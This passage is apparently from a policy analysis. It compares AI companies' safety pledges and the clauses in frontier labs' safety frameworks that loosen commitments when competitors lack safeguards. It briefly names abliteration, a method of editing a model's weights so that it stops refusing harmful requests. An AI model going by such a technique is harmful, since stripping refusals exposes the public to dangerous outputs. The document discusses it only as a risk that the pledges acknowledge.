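| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance (an aim only) |

The companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Even so, the dates they did set are a real improvement, and small membership probably helped, because six companies can meet and agree on dates more easily than twenty companies from six countries can.

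The accord's origins give less support to the case for small groups. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. He also circulated the draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support for it, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg described the result as "an accord that the whole industry could come to". If he wrote it with the whole industry in mind, the text may be modest for the reason critics of wide membership give, even though only six companies signed. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft were at the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

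### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a broader pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, according to the list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026):

- **At the frontier:** Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **Other Seoul signatories:** Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral.
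- **Newcomers:** Black Forest Labs (image generation), Domyn (models for regulated industries), Hugging Face (a platform for sharing models), Sakana AI (a Japanese research company) and Synthesia (video avatars).

Google and Meta didn't sign. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, leaves out Sakana AI, so that company's status is slightly uncertain.

In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers of frontier models promise to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also promise a clear governance structure with "independent oversight". They and the governments and researchers who signed agree to share information about serious incidents and to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations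 in a standard format.

The Paris Call goes beyond the Seoul commitments in some respects. It covers models that a company uses only internally, and it acknowledges the danger of abliteration, a technique for altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. But developers need only support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Read literally, the last phrase lets a company carry on as before, so this clause commits developers to almost nothing.

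Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak. The article also notes that the signatories agreed on no shared limits on risk. That criticism is fair, but it does little to support the case against wide membership, because the six companies at the White House agreed on no shared limits either.

The most important duties apply to "developers of frontier models", a phrase the text doesn't define, so Synthesia and Hugging Face could sign without taking on much. The Seoul definition has the same weakness. But the signatories also affirm that each company's responsibility depends on its role. That is at least a step towards Gilligan's solution, though nobody has worked out which duties go with which role.

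### Clause by clause

| | Seoul commitments | White House Joint Commitment | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 20 (16 at first) | 6 | 10 |
| Capability thresholds | Each company sets its own | None | None |
| When a model is too dangerous | Don't develop or deploy it | Fix the problems that controls and audits find | Be able to shut it down |
| Outside checks | Explain what role outsiders play, if any | Hire an independent auditor or evaluator | Support independent evaluation where appropriate |
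| Oversight inside the company | Assign roles and resources | Independent board committee | Clear structure with independent oversight |
| Deadlines | Framework by February 2025 | December 2026 and January 2027, added later | None |

The Seoul pledge has the most members, with twenty companies, and the most demanding clauses on thresholds and halting. The six companies at the White House promised nothing on either point. This suggests that wide membership is not the main thing that makes promises weak.

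The promises about outside checks fit the critics' view better. The six accepted an auditor without qualification, the ten accepted evaluation where appropriate, and the twenty only had to explain what role outsiders play. An auditor is also a substantial new duty for some of the six, since several leading companies' frameworks previously had no independent audit. However, the auditor will only assess whether each company's controls work as intended, and the company still decides what those controls are meant to do.

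Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three pledges, so their promises can be compared across different groups of signatories. Both accepted thresholds alongside Samsung and Naver. Alongside Synthesia, they accepted a vaguer form of outside evaluation than they had at the White House. Neither seems to have promised steadily less as the group got larger.

### Why three pledges can't settle it

These pledges differ in timing as well as size. The British and Korean hosts wanted companies to plan for severe risks when few had done so. By late 2026, all six companies at the White House had frameworks, and California's law required them from large frontier developers, so there was less need to ask for thresholds again.

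The politics differed too. Duball explains that the White House pledge was a stopgap for a president who opposed federal legislation. It followed a hack of Hugging Face over which OpenAI is being sued. Macron needed wording that both the companies and several governments, including those of Bahrain and Norway, could accept, so a vague clause in the Paris Call could easily be a concession to a government rather than to a company.

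The content of a pledge also affects who signs it, so the membership can't be treated simply as the cause of the text. Google and Meta, for example, may have stayed out of the Paris Call because they disliked a clause, or because the American government didn't sign.

The published copies of the Paris Call don't quite match. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both call for urgent results in "verification", but the Canadian copy omits that word from the same sentence. Canada may just have posted an earlier draft. Still, a difference like this could reveal dilution if someone present at the negotiations explained who wanted the word in or out.

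A better comparison would change only the membership and keep the host and subject the same. The White House pledge of 2023 comes closest, since a second, mostly less advanced group joined it within two months. The government changed the definition of covered models for the newcomers, but apparently didn't renegotiate the text that the first seven companies had signed. Adding less advanced companies therefore left the original written commitments intact, as Gilligan would predict when members can have different duties.

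### What a signature tells outsiders

Wide membership can also make a pledge less credible even if its wording stays the same, and critics have firmer evidence for this effect. Only ten to twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories have a proper safety framework, depending on whether Naver's and Cohere's count, so a signature alone doesn't reliably show that a company has one.

A shorter list would have been more informative. Five of the six companies at or near the frontier in 2024 (all but Mistral) have a framework, including all three leaders.

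Dilution of this kind would weaken the leaders' promises only if the leaders made less effort because signing no longer set them apart. That is possible, but OpenAI and Anthropic have their own published policies and plenty of other ways to advertise them, so being on the Seoul list was probably never a large part of what they gained from their efforts.

The hosts could fix most of the problem without turning anyone away. They could mark on the official list which companies have published a framework, and remove any company that misses the deadline by more than a year.

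### Clauses about competitors

The leaders' own frameworks contain better evidence about what makes them promise less. Several allow weaker safeguards if other developers don't have comparable ones.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 is the most explicit about when another developer's conduct can loosen a company's commitments. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

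Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It reasoned that its models would then add little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge the danger openly and to press the US government for regulation.

In February 2026, Anthropic went further and rebuilt the policy around this problem. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Time* reported that the company now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make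 sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

| Framework | What allows a weaker promise | Who could set it off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another frontier developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Leaders and fast followers |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer reaches a threshold without equivalent safeguards | In principle, anyone who reaches it |
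| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other relevant organisations don't adopt similar protections | Unclear |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model wouldn't "uniquely" enable a catastrophe | Anyone who already offers an equivalent model |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic isn't leading the race | Close rivals |

*The last column is an interpretation, since none of the frameworks names a competitor.*

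### Close rivals or trailing developers

Anthropic's 2026 clause can only refer to close rivals, because whether Anthropic leads depends on OpenAI and Google, not on Naver. Kaplan's remark about competitors "blazing ahead" supports this reading. Anthropic's other reasons for the change included a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model has crossed a threshold. None of them involved weak companies signing the same pledge.

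The safeguard clauses are broader because they depend on what a model can do. Read literally, Anthropic's 2024 clause would have applied if a company two years behind had reached the biological threshold with no protections. In practice, a company that far behind would probably add little risk. A company close behind the leaders that publishes its weights is much more likely to trigger such a clause.

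Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3, for example, would be the kind of event OpenAI's clause describes if OpenAI agreed with Anthropic's researchers about the model's hacking ability and weak safeguards. Keeping Zhipu off the Seoul list wouldn't have prevented the release or stopped OpenAI from using the clause.

These clauses therefore count against the dilution argument, at least as an account of why leaders weaken their promises. The leaders say they will do less if capable rivals lack safeguards, but not that they will do less if those rivals sign the same document. Companies have an interest in blaming competitors, so their stated reasons aren't conclusive. OpenAI has promised to announce any change it makes under its clause, and an announcement that named the competitor would be much better evidence than anything available now.

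To include this kind of rivalry in the three-firm example, suppose that neither A nor B will promise more than six weeks of testing beyond what a close rival does. While C is far behind, it doesn't count as a rival, so A can still promise twelve weeks and B eight. Once C catches up, A and B will each promise at most six weeks if C stays outside the pledge and does no testing, or up to eight if C joins and does its two weeks.

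C's modest promise then adds two weeks of testing at each of the three firms, but only if C keeps it. Zhipu caught up without publishing the framework it had promised, so its signature gave the leaders no reason to promise more.
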